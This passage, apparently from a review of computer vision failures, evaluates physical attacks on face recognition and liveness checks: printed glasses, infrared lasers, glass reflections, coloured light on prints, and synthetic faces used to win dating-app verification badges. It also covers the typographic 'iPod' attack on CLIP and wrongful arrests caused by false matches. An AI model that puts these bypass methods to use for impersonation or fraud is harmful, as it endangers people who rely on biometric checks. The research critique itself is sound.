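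Checks for a live face may also detect flat patterns. AT3D, a 2023 attack, instead uses a 3D-printed piece that fits over part of the face. *Face De-Identification* reports that it got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. This is stronger evidence about real products than a success on ArcFace, but *Adversarial Camouflage* notes that the attack requires specialised printing and a precise fit.

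### Light that the camera sees

Unlike a printed pattern, light can be adjusted during an attack if the first attempt fails. Some researchers have projected patterns onto the face, but Wang and colleagues consider the equipment too bulky and conspicuous for most real settings. They instead put a small infrared laser in a pair of glasses. People nearby can't see the beam, but the camera records rings of light and a bright spot over the wearer's face.

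Wang and colleagues' figure of 80% within eight seconds can't be compared directly with a success rate per photograph, because many systems keep taking pictures until they recognise someone, and an attacker needs only one that works. They also used their knowledge of the system and its stored faces to choose pairs of attackers and targets that were likely to succeed, which someone who wants to pass for one particular person can't do.

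The laser also has to point at the camera from a steady distance. Wang and colleagues consider a person standing 20 to 60 centimetres from the camera, which fits a door terminal much better than a surveillance camera.

Dodging differs from a simpler attack that stops the system from finding any face. At some stadiums and exhibition halls, a gate opens only after the system detects a face that isn't on a blocklist. A banned visitor who hides his face from the detector stays outside, but dodging gets him in because the system detects his face and fails to match it to the blocklist.

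Earlier infrared attacks achieved less. One used lights on a cap. Wang and colleagues report that it worked for one wearer, who could be mistaken for four people but couldn't choose which. Another used lights on glasses to prevent face detection. Wang and colleagues ran the published pictures of that attack through two newer detectors, and both found the faces.

### A face reflected in glass

*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) adapts an old stage illusion in which a pane of glass reflects a bright image, so that the audience sees a ghost among the actors. In the attack, the glass stands between a camera and one person's face and reflects a picture of another person's face, so that the camera sees the two faces mixed. Fitzsimmons and Czajka claim that this mixture defeats the face comparison, the liveness check and the check for morphs (pictures that blend two people's faces to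 match both) at the same time.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka displayed photographs of 100 people on a laptop screen and reflected other people's photographs over them from a tablet. They argue that living subjects would not have changed their conclusions, but the experiment included none, so it can't confirm this.

They tested five open face recognition networks at two thresholds. At the looser one, a network should falsely match 5% of pairs of different people. At the stricter one, it should falsely match 1%. The table gives the share of video frames in which each network accepted the mixture as the reflected person:

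| Network | Threshold for 5% false matches | Threshold for 1% false matches |
|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.47% | 0% |
| ArcFace | 6.73% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 6.07% | 2.84% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 5.52% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 7.26% |

The first column is weak evidence of impersonation, because acceptance rates of 6% or 9% are only slightly above the 5% of strangers that a network already accepts. The comparison is approximate, because Fitzsimmons and Czajka set the thresholds on other collections of faces. The 1% column is stronger evidence, since the rates for three of the networks are well above 1%. Averages over all the frames may also understate the effect of a strong reflection, because the reflection's brightness varied during each video.

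The paper's headline success rate is much higher, at 32.75% for ArcFace. But in 25.34% of all frames, ArcFace matched the mixture to someone who was in neither photograph. Such an error might help an attacker who is willing to pass for anyone in the gallery, but not one who wants to impersonate a particular person.

The liveness results don't support the claim either. Three liveness models accepted between 79.8% and 96.3% of the frames with strong reflections. Even without any reflection, they accepted 90% to 95% of the frames, although these showed photographs on a laptop screen, which a liveness check should reject. Adding the reflection lowered the acceptance rate on two of the three models.

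The morph detectors, which Fitzsimmons and Czajka trained themselves, missed between 16% and 61% of the attack frames at the stricter of two settings. This is better evidence that a reflection can get past a detector trained on digitally blended faces. But the mixture hardly ever worked as a morph, since at most 0.39% of frames counted as matching both people, even at the looser threshold. The paper reports rates for the three kinds of check separately, but not the share of frames that passed all three, so its claim to defeat them together is unproven.

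### Phones and commercial services

In 2021 the Chinese company RealAI reported that a person wearing printed glasses had unlocked 19 Android phones registered to someone else but had failed to unlock an iPhone. This extended the printed-glasses attack from laboratory networks to consumer products. The 19 is a number of phones, not a success rate per attempt or per wearer, and it is weak evidence about phones made since.

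A face recognition system that resists impersonation may still fail to recognise its owner in disguise. Several participants in the *Adversarial Camouflage* study reported that Face ID, the iPhone's face recognition system, would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint. *Adversarial Camouflage* suggests that the phone uses a particularly strict threshold because unlocking for the wrong person is a serious mistake. This is consistent with both the resistance to impersonation and the failed unlocks. A phone's owner can usually type a passcode after a failed unlock, but an equally strict surveillance system may fail to recognise someone it is looking for.

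Kim and colleagues tested CompareFaces, an Amazon service that compares two pictures and returns a confidence score. They generated synthetic faces that looked like different people from the targets and uploaded them as image files. An attempt succeeded only if the service matched the synthetic face to the target and the face had a chosen trait that the target lacked. For example, the service had to match a woman's photograph to a synthetic face that Amazon's own software classified as male.

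At the default threshold of 0.8, up to 93.87% of attempts succeeded in the main tests. The rate fell to 66.62% with another face generator and set of pictures. At 0.99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, success rates in the main tests ranged from 0% to 13.70%. These thresholds apply to Amazon's confidence score, so they aren't comparable with the cosine thresholds of 0.34 and 0.50 in the earlier example.

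A further test, on a collection of celebrity photographs, produced higher rates at the strict threshold:

| Chosen trait of the synthetic face | Success at 0.8 | Success at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 94.2% | 14.6% |
| Female | 92.0% | 8.6% |
| White | 98.2% | 41.0% |
| Black | 99.2% | 40.8% |
| Asian | 98.8% | 24.6% |

The abstract's figure of 100 comparisons per target excludes a one-time preparation step of up to 10,000 comparisons, which an attacker can reuse for later targets. Without that step, the highest success rate in the main tests at a threshold of 0.99 was below 1.5%. Without any queries to Amazon, success on the celebrity photographs ranged from 22.2% to 62.8% at a threshold of 0.8 and never exceeded 6.6% at 0.99.

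Kim and colleagues also tried synthetic profile pictures on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. They used their own selfies to make pictures that appeared to show different people but still matched the researcher. The researcher then took the app's live check as himself. The team reports obtaining verification badges on all three apps, but describes the attack as only partially effective on Tinder.

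The person in front of the camera during this live check was real and undisguised. The deception was in the profile picture, so even a perfect test for masks and screens would not have detected it. The badge could make a romance scam more convincing, since it marks the person in the picture as genuine. Kim and colleagues used only their own faces and give no number of attempts, so the test shows that the deception is possible but not how often it would work.

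Neither result shows that a stranger can pass as a chosen person on Amazon's service by wearing a disguise. To use a synthetic face, an attacker must be able to submit a picture of his choice, which he can do on a dating profile but not at a guarded door with a camera.

### What makes an attack a practical threat

Academic work on adversarial examples has often treated invisible changes as the ideal. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, asked people in industry whether they agreed. They recruited 40 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them examples of faint pixel changes and visible attacks such as patches and coloured light. Of these workers, 78% considered the visible attacks more harmful in practice and 98% considered them easier to carry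 out.

The respondents cared most about whether an attack was cheap and simple to operate, then whether it was easy to learn, and lastly whether it required expert knowledge. These priorities make sense for an unattended door, where nobody would notice a strange pattern. Half said customers had already reported problems with visible attacks, but more than half thought products should also defend against faint ones.

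This small opinion survey can't establish how often attacks happen. Cao and colleagues also included their own attack among the examples and told respondents how well it had performed, which may have helped it rank as the most threatening. The attempts to fool the identity service ID.me are better evidence for the respondents' general view, because none of the methods NIST mentions in that case requires a calculated pattern.

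Cao and colleagues' own attack is one of the simple kind. They held up a printed photograph of the target under coloured light so that an anti-spoofing model would classify the print as a live face. In the laboratory, the model accepted 7% of the prints under ordinary light and, in the best conditions, 96% under coloured light. In those conditions, 88% of all attempts passed the whole system, which also checks picture quality and compares faces. The lamp and tripod cost less than $38.

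The same kind of attack fooled two companies' anti-spoofing models in only 10.6% and 3.2% of 500 photographs. The researchers chose the colours at random because they had too little access to the models to find the best ones, and better colours might have raised the rates. The commercial systems also imposed conditions that the laboratory model lacked. For example, the photograph had to include the area around the face, which exposed the edges of the paper, and one company's system often rejected pictures taken in coloured light before the anti-spoofing model examined them.

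Query limits slow some other attacks but do not rule them out. Kaznacheev and colleagues list limits for commercial services that range from 20 requests a minute on one free plan to 100 a second on some paid ones. The 10,000 comparisons used to make their forehead patch would take more than eight hours at the lowest rate and less than two minutes at the highest. They did not test the patch on any of these services, and a pattern that lowers a person's similarity on ArcFace may have much less effect on a commercial network.

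## Ordinary photographs and written words that lead to absurd labels

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that Inception v3, the classifier that mistook a printed turtle for a rifle, also labelled a photograph of an overturned school bus "snowplow". Only the bus's position was unusual. Nobody had put a pattern on the bus or altered the photograph. An object's surface, its surroundings or words in view can also lead a classifier to an absurd label.

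### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

To test many poses, Alcorn and colleagues bought 3D models of 30 objects, including 20 vehicles. They rendered them against a plain background, because a classifier can sometimes name an object from its surroundings alone. In ordinary views, Inception v3 labelled 83.23% of the renders correctly. The researchers then randomly varied each object's rotation and its position in the camera's view. For the median object, Inception v3 was right only 3.09% of the time. Its wrong labels included almost all of its 1,000 classes. It labelled a fire truck a "school bus" in one unusual pose and a "fireboat" in another, each with a softmax score of 0.98.

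The 3.09% figure overstates the effect of turning an object over, because the distance to the camera also varied and most of the correct answers came from objects that were fairly close. Alcorn and colleagues describe many, but not all, of the misclassified renders as recognisable to people.

In another test, which isolates rotation better, they started from poses the network had labelled correctly and changed one thing at a time. For a typical object, tilting it forwards or backwards to a random angle made the label wrong in 83% of cases, and turning it left or right did so in 69%. The smallest tilt that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees.

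The same pictures also fooled other networks. AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of the renders that Inception v3 had got wrong with a score of at least 0.9. But AlexNet also got more than 99% of random poses wrong, so this is limited evidence of a shared weakness. The two networks gave the same wrong label in only 10.1% of cases.

Training a network on more poses helped mostly with the objects it had seen. After Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on renders of 3D models in many poses, its error rate on random poses of the same models fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. Its error rate on different models of the same kinds of object was still 89.2%.

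Newer systems are much better at recognizing objects in unusual poses. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested five image classifiers, seven vision-language models and a group of people on rotated 3D objects. Each question offered the right label and one wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. People with unlimited time chose the right label for 98.9% of the rotated objects, compared with 97.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 70.1% for SWAG, the best classifier. The GPT-4 and Claude models of the time also did clearly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones.

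The selection of pictures was somewhat biased against the models. Ollikka and colleagues had chosen 45 of the 96 rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong. On the other 51, SWAG's score rose to 82%, while people were nearly perfect. The test also offered only two options, so it can't show how often a model would produce an absurd label without being given one.

All these models are now old. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports a different weakness in vision-language models, using pictures whose meaning can change when turned upside down. The models could recognise the rotated picture when shown it, but failed to predict from the original what it would show upside down.

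### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a program to combine the shape of a cat with the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. (Convolutional neural networks, or CNNs, were the usual design for image classifiers at the time.) A person sees a strange cat, but the classifier ResNet-50 labelled the image "Indian elephant" with a softmax score of 0.639, followed by "indri", a kind of lemur, with 0.264 and "black swan" with 0.096. Its top label for the original cat photograph was "tabby cat".

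A program made the picture by transferring the surface of one picture to the contents of another, without searching for an image that would fool ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories, including cats, cars, bottles and clocks, and showed them to people for 300 milliseconds each. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1%, and the other three networks 17.2% to 42.9%.

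The researchers concluded that these networks recognise objects mainly by texture. Later work has found several faults in the test. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the program also spread the texture over the background, so the texture filled more of the picture than the shape did. The program often carried over colours and pieces of outline as well. Participants answered by clicking small icons of the objects' outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

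The background alone seems to strongly affect how much networks rely on shape. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background's texture raised ordinary networks' preference for shape about as much as retraining them on pictures with altered textures did.

Many of the pictures are also hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested convolutional networks with all 1,000 of their labels instead of the 16 categories. On average, the networks' answers matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters matched neither. The usual score ignores such answers, so a network that matched the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% would score the same as one that matched them in 80% and 20%.

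Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from normal photographs and measured how much accuracy classifiers lost. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after they smoothed away the texture. It kept 83% after they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline but leaves many parts intact. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts, it kept 28%, compared with 62% for a ResNet-50 with modern training and 76% for people.

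The older network therefore seems to have relied mostly on the shapes of small parts. The cat with elephant skin still shows that texture can override an outline anyone would recognise, but it is weak evidence that texture causes most mistakes on normal photographs.

Vision-language models choose the shape more often than ResNet-50 did. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave them the same 16 categories, and their preference for shape ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Rewording the question could move that preference as low as 49% or as high as 72%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image encoders still favour texture when the two cues conflict, and that adding language to their training shifts them towards shape. Both results come from the disputed kind of picture, so they are better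 for comparing models than for explaining everyday errors.

### Animals in unexpected places

Training photographs usually show an animal in its normal surroundings, and the label applies to the whole picture. A classifier can therefore reduce its training loss by learning the surroundings as well as the animal. In a hypothetical example from *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025), a classifier that has learned to treat the sea as a sign of a shark may mislabel a shark lying on sand.

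*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a commercial labelling service that recognised cows in a mountain pasture. For cows on a beach, the service's five most confident labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

The surroundings can also lead a classifier to name something that isn't there. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) found in *Natural Adversarial Examples* that classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, and snow with shovels. Classifiers labelled photographs of a swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". The researchers identified these patterns by looking through tens of thousands of misclassified photographs. This is a good way to notice a likely cause, but it can't rule out that colour or pose contributed to a particular mistake.

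Collins and colleagues suggest that different classifiers learn the same misleading cues because their training sets contain the same coincidences. They tested a related idea by generating pictures of one class that include features of another. These pictures fooled other models far more often than earlier generated pictures did, which fits their explanation.

### A test made of failures

Hendrycks and colleagues used such mistakes to build ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs that a standard network misclassifies. They took 200 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which researchers trained most of the classifiers described so far. They chose these classes so that confusing any two would be a glaring error, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a mix-up between similar breeds of terrier.

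They then collected photographs of these 200 classes from public websites and filtered them in three steps:

1. They gave each photograph to two versions of ResNet-50, ten times with different crops. They deleted it if any crop got the right label, or if either network gave the right class a score above 0.15.
2. They allowed each particular confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, at most 15 times.
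3. They looked through the rest and kept clear photographs that showed only one of the classes.

For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. The first step left 8,925, the second left 1,452, and they finally picked 80.

The filter guarantees that ResNet-50 does badly, but not that other networks do. If another network's errors were unrelated to ResNet-50's, its accuracy on the photographs that passed the filter would be about as high as usual, which for these 200 classes is 90% or more. DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, got only about 2% right. This is good evidence that the networks share weaknesses, but it doesn't mean that DenseNet-121 fails on 98% of the photographs people take, since only 11% of the dragonfly photographs passed even the first step of the filter.

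A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A, and the best model in the original tests, DeiT-base, scored 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% right. Hendrycks's team also tried training on pictures with altered textures. This method had raised the share of answers based on shape from 22% to 81% in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, but it improved accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points, which also suggests that texture explains few of these errors.

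The best models have since caught up with that human estimate. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that the largest version of an image encoder from Meta labels more than 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. Models still make natural errors, however. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that an older network got wrong, and the same filter applied to a 2025 model would select different ones.

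Progress has also been uneven. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026) audited 22 open vision-language models on classification, question answering and marking objects in a picture. SigLIP2, a family of models from Google, did best overall. The weakest results on ImageNet-A came from versions of an older model, CLIP, that other researchers had retrained to resist small pixel changes. They got 34.17% right, less than ordinary CLIP. Hendrycks and colleagues had seen a similar but smaller effect when training against pixel attacks reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17% to 1.68%.

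The audit also used generated pictures of animals in odd situations, such as two green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day. CLIP labelled 38.25% of them correctly. Jia and colleagues call these pictures natural, but a program had searched many descriptions for the ones whose pictures most often fooled a classifier. The low score therefore can't show how CLIP would do on odd pictures that weren't selected this way.

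### When the recorded label is at fault

Some apparent mistakes by classifiers are mistakes in the test. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's standard test collection are wrong. Many ImageNet photographs also show several objects that have their own ImageNet labels, but carry only one label. If a photograph of a desk is labelled "keyboard" and the classifier answers "mouse", the test counts this as an error even though both objects are in view.

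A filter that keeps only a classifier's failures increases the share of mislabeled photographs. Suppose 1% of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs showed something else. Nearly all of those 814 would pass the first step, because a network's correct label would not match the wrong tag. They would then make up about 9% of the 8,925 photographs that remained. Without the manual check, ImageNet-A would have contained many pictures that the classifier had labeled correctly.

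Hendrycks and colleagues took the objection seriously. Graduate students memorised the classes and spent several months selecting the pictures by hand. The researchers also left out classes that tend to appear together, such as bees and honeycombs. They estimate human accuracy at about 90%, so some doubtful pictures probably remain, but these can't explain a score of 2%.

Faulty labels can't explain the errors on rotated objects, because Alcorn and colleagues rendered each picture from a 3D model of a known object. Some objects may have been unrecognisable from certain angles, but people identified nearly all the rotated objects in Ollikka and colleagues' test.

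The objection is strongest for pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Geirhos and colleagues told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. "Elephant" is an odd label for a cat with elephant skin, but it does match the texture.

### A paper label on an apple

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a piece of paper with the handwritten word "iPod" on a green apple and photographed it. CLIP, which OpenAI had released that year, labelled the photograph "iPod" with a softmax score of 0.997. Without the paper, CLIP labelled the apple "Granny Smith" with a score of 0.856. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues call this a typographic attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). It can be done with a pen and requires no calculation or access to the model. Words on shop signs, packaging and T-shirts can cause the same error without an attacker.

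CLIP learned from pictures and their captions on the web. It has one network for pictures and another for text, and training brings each picture's embedding close to its caption's. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a phrase for each label, such as "a photo of an iPod". The answer is the phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. Web pictures often contain words that also appear in their captions, so the embedding of a picture of the word "iPod" can be close to that of the phrase "a photo of an iPod".

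The score is so high partly because CLIP multiplies the cosine similarities by about 100 before applying softmax. If the similarity were 0.25 for the apple phrase and 0.31 for the iPod phrase, the difference after multiplication would be 6. With only these two labels, "iPod" would then score 0.998, even though the two similarities are close.

Jia and colleagues found that some open models still had this problem in 2026. One of their tests used 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading printed or handwritten word attached, for example on a sticker. The versions of CLIP retrained to resist pixel changes named the object correctly in only 31.6% of them. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the answer showed that ordinary CLIP's attention moved from the object to the word.

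SigLIP2 and BLIP2, another open model, were less affected. Their heat maps stayed mostly on the object when it was easy to recognise but moved towards the words when it was unclear, so written words can still change the answers of these newer models. Misleading text also lowered the accuracy of models that answer questions about a picture, although SigLIP2's image encoder was fairly stable in that task too.

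The audit mostly tested image encoders with small components added for each task, and it did not include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that testing encoders this way may not reflect how a complete system behaves.

### Two errors in everyday use

On 20 October 2025, an AI system that searches security camera footage for guns raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A 16-year-old student was sitting outside after football practice with an empty crisp packet. Armed police arrived, ordered him to his knees, handcuffed and searched him, and found no weapon. The student said he had been holding the packet with both hands and one finger out, and that the police told him it looked like a gun.

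The school district's security staff had reviewed and cancelled the false alert, but the principal did not know this and reported the alert to the officer assigned to the school, who called the police. Omnilert, which makes the system, said that it had worked as intended, because its purpose is to pass possible threats to people for checking.

This defence is reasonable only if the checking works, because even a very accurate detector will produce false alerts when it examines enough pictures. A system that checked one frame per second from each of 100 cameras would examine 8.64 million frames a day. If it wrongly reported a gun in one frame out of a million, it would raise about nine false alerts every day. These figures are invented, and a real system may combine several frames before it raises an alert, but they show why someone must be able to stop a false alert before the police arrive.

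In the other case, the software developer Jacky Alciné found in June 2015 that Google Photos, which sorts users' pictures by their contents, had labelled photographs of him and a friend "gorillas". Both of them are Black, and the label repeated an old racist insult. The error did lasting damage to the product's reputation. Google apologised and said it would work on recognising darker-skinned faces better and choosing more carefully which words to apply to pictures of people.

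Google at first responded by removing the label. In January 2018 *Wired* reported that Google Photos found no pictures for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", even in a test collection that contained these animals. Google confirmed that it had blocked the terms. When *The New York Times* repeated the test in 2023, the app still could not find gorillas. Blocking the word prevents the insult, but users can't search for their own zoo photographs, and nobody outside Google can tell whether the underlying model would still make the mistake.

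## False face matches without any attack

A face recognition system that is almost always right can still make regular mistakes. A single one-to-many search may compare one face with millions of others, so an error that is very rare in any one comparison can become routine.

### The arithmetic of a large gallery

Suppose that a system, at its chosen threshold, wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. If the person in the photograph isn't in the gallery, any match is false. NIST uses a simple model for this case. Write *f* for the false match rate of a single comparison and *N* for the number of people in the gallery. The search avoids a false match only if all *N* comparisons fall below the threshold, so

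chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

With *f* at one in a million, the results are:

| People in the gallery | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

A search of a gallery of one million faces returns one false match on average. About 37% of searches return no one, 37% return one stranger and 26% return two or more.

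The formula also shows how accurate a system must be to work on a national scale. With a gallery of 12 million, it can make only about one false match in 12 billion comparisons if it is to return a stranger in just one search out of 1,000.

NIST notes that most one-to-many algorithms compare the photograph with each stored face in this way, but that a significant minority work differently and don't follow the formula. The model also treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true of real faces, because a gallery may contain, for example, the person's brother.

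### Why the wrong person looks right

A face search picks the person in the gallery, perhaps out of millions, whose photograph is closest to the one submitted, so even a wrong top candidate usually resembles the person sought. According to NIST's *Annex 17* (2019), larger galleries tend to produce higher scores because they contain more similar people. Enlarging a gallery makes it more likely to include the culprit, but if he still isn't there, the top candidate will usually look more like him than the one from the smaller gallery did.

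Accidental false matches are harder to notice than many deliberate ones. Anyone could see that the man in the printed glasses wasn't Milla Jovovich, but a detective who compares a suspect's photograph with a lookalike's may well agree with the software, because he is judging the same resemblance that led it to rank the lookalike first.

Witnesses can make the same mistake. In a photo line-up, police show a witness the suspect's picture among "fillers", pictures of people they know to be innocent. According to a lawsuit described in Global News' *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition error*, a candidate from a face search is likely to resemble the culprit more than the fillers do, so the witness tends to choose him even if he is innocent. In *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance*, Yu and Wessler link at least seven wrongful arrests in the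 United States to such line-ups.

### Members of Congress and arrest photographs

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, spent $12.33 using Amazon's Rekognition service to compare all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The service matched 28 members to photographs of other people. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that the matched members included Republicans and Democrats, men and women, and legislators of all ages.

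Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots* gives a false match rate of just over 5%, which is the share of searches that returned a false match. The service compared 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, making about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members matched only one photograph, there was one false match in about 480,000 comparisons. At that rate, searching a gallery of 12 million for someone who isn't in it would return about 25 false matches on average.

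The ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%. Amazon objected that this was too low for identifying people and said it advised police to use at least 95%. The objection is fair regarding the count of 28 false matches, because raising the threshold can only remove false matches. But customers who don't change the default will also be using 80%.

Amazon also said that police should use the service only to "narrow the field", according to MIT Technology Review's *Lawmakers will look more closely at facial-recognition software*. This is hard to reconcile with its first defence. An investigative search returns its best candidates whatever their scores, so a stricter threshold makes no difference, and at most one of those candidates can be the right person.

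ACLU of Northern California's *Amazon facial surveillance technology falsely identifies 28 members* reports that the false matches fell disproportionately on members of colour, including six members of the Congressional Black Caucus. The software may have been less accurate on their faces, but the gallery could also have contributed. If a large share of the people in it were Black, Black legislators had more chances of resembling someone in it, even if the software was equally accurate for everyone.

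### A face on a bus and a film star's photograph

In the Chinese city of Ningbo, a large street screen displays the faces of people whom cameras catch jaywalking. In November 2018 it showed Dong Mingzhu, chair of the air-conditioner maker Gree Electric. Tang (2018), in *AI Mistakes Bus-Side Ad for Famous CEO, Charges Her With Jaywalking*, reports that the camera had photographed an advertisement with her face on the side of a bus. The screen also showed her government ID and gave her surname as "Ju", according to Engadget's *Chinese facial recognition confuses bus ad with jaywalker* (2018).

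The police deleted the offence and said they had upgraded the system to reduce false recognitions. The system had mistaken a picture of Dong on a bus for a pedestrian. It had matched her face correctly, so a stricter threshold would not have helped. An attacker who holds up a photograph exploits the same weakness, but in this case nobody was trying to deceive the camera. NIST (2021) removed pictures of faces on T-shirts, tattoos and wall photographs from its tests, so its results are a poor guide to how often this happens.

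New York police have run face recognition searches using photographs of people they knew were not the suspects. In April 2017 a shop's security camera recorded a man who appeared to be stealing beer, but the picture was too pixelated to produce a useful match. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the police searched with photographs of Harrelson instead. CBS News' *NYPD Used Woody Harrelson Photo To Find Lookalike Beer Thief* reports that the search returned several possible matches and led to one arrest. The department also used a photograph of a New York Knicks basketball player to search for another man.

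A search like this finds people who look like Harrelson. Whether they also look like the thief depends on how accurate the detective's impression was, and a high match score doesn't measure that. The software can therefore compare two faces correctly and still produce a very weak lead. The person the police arrested may have been guilty, so this isn't a confirmed false match.

The search became public through police records that Clare Garvie, then a researcher at Georgetown Law, obtained after more than two years of litigation. According to FOX 5 NY's *NYPD defends how it uses facial-recognition tech*, the records also describe how the department edited photographs before searching with them. The department replied that face recognition had given it leads to murderers, rapists, burglars and missing people, which is a reason to use face recognition but doesn't justify searching with somebody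 else's face.

### What the NIST tests measure

NIST reports two error rates for one-to-many search. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return anyone with a score above the threshold. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that do not return the right person with a score above the threshold.

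In results from July 2024, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC had a false negative rate of 0.15% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) concludes that the company's systems identified people correctly 99.85% of the time, but that figure applies only to people in the gallery.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches, 600 for people who are in the gallery and 400 for people who aren't. With NEC's error rates, the system would miss about one of the 600 and return a stranger for fewer than one of the 400. If the police remove the threshold and ask for the best candidates, the same software returns a wrong top candidate in all 400 searches for people who aren't in the gallery, so its low error rates don't protect a lookalike who is.

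The latest results are from August 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face recognition software, reports that it ranked first in most of the scenarios NIST tested, including searches of 12 million people. It also says that its errors on visa and border photographs fell by more than 40% compared with its 2025 submission. The company chose which results to highlight, and it reports this reduction without giving the error rates.

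Face recognition has improved a great deal over the past decade. Slides by Grother, a scientist at NIST, show two algorithms from 2014 failing to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 match the same photographs with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach.

Poor photographs still cause errors. In NIST's 2019 tests, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches of 12 million people with good portrait photographs. Most of the remaining errors came from ageing over many years, facial injuries and poor image quality. For at least 5% of images, the search often ranked the right person first, but the score was too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a person had to decide. Blur and low resolution can also produce many more false positives.

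Police often have pictures much worse than a portrait. In November 2023 an officer in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, was investigating an attempt to lure a child out of a McDonald's. According to the lawsuit described in Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a screen. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A search with these photographs returned Robert Dillon as a match, though he lived about 300 miles away, and the police report gave the software's confidence as 93%. Deputies arrested him in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charge after his lawyer showed that he had been at work on the day of the incident.

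Error rates can also differ between groups of people. NIST (2019) searched 1.6 million arrest photographs held by the FBI and found higher false positive rates for African American women. Not every algorithm had this problem, and the most equitable were also among the most accurate. More recently, the top-ranked algorithms have shown very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. This benefits a police force only if it uses one of those algorithms.

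Most of the people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after a false match are Black, although Dillon is white. Lower software accuracy on Black faces may explain part of the pattern, but the pattern could also depend on whose photographs are in the galleries and which suspects the police search for.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. A search with Clearview AI, a face recognition service, returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. A Fargo detective compared her pictures with the suspect's and decided she was the culprit. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July while she was looking after four children.

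Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* reports that the woman spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers came to collect her. She had never been to North Dakota, and nobody from the Fargo police had spoken to her before the arrest. Her lawyer then obtained bank records showing that she was buying cigarettes and depositing benefit cheques in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the time of the thefts. Prosecutors dropped the case on 24 December, 163 days after her arrest, by which time she had lost her home, car and dog.

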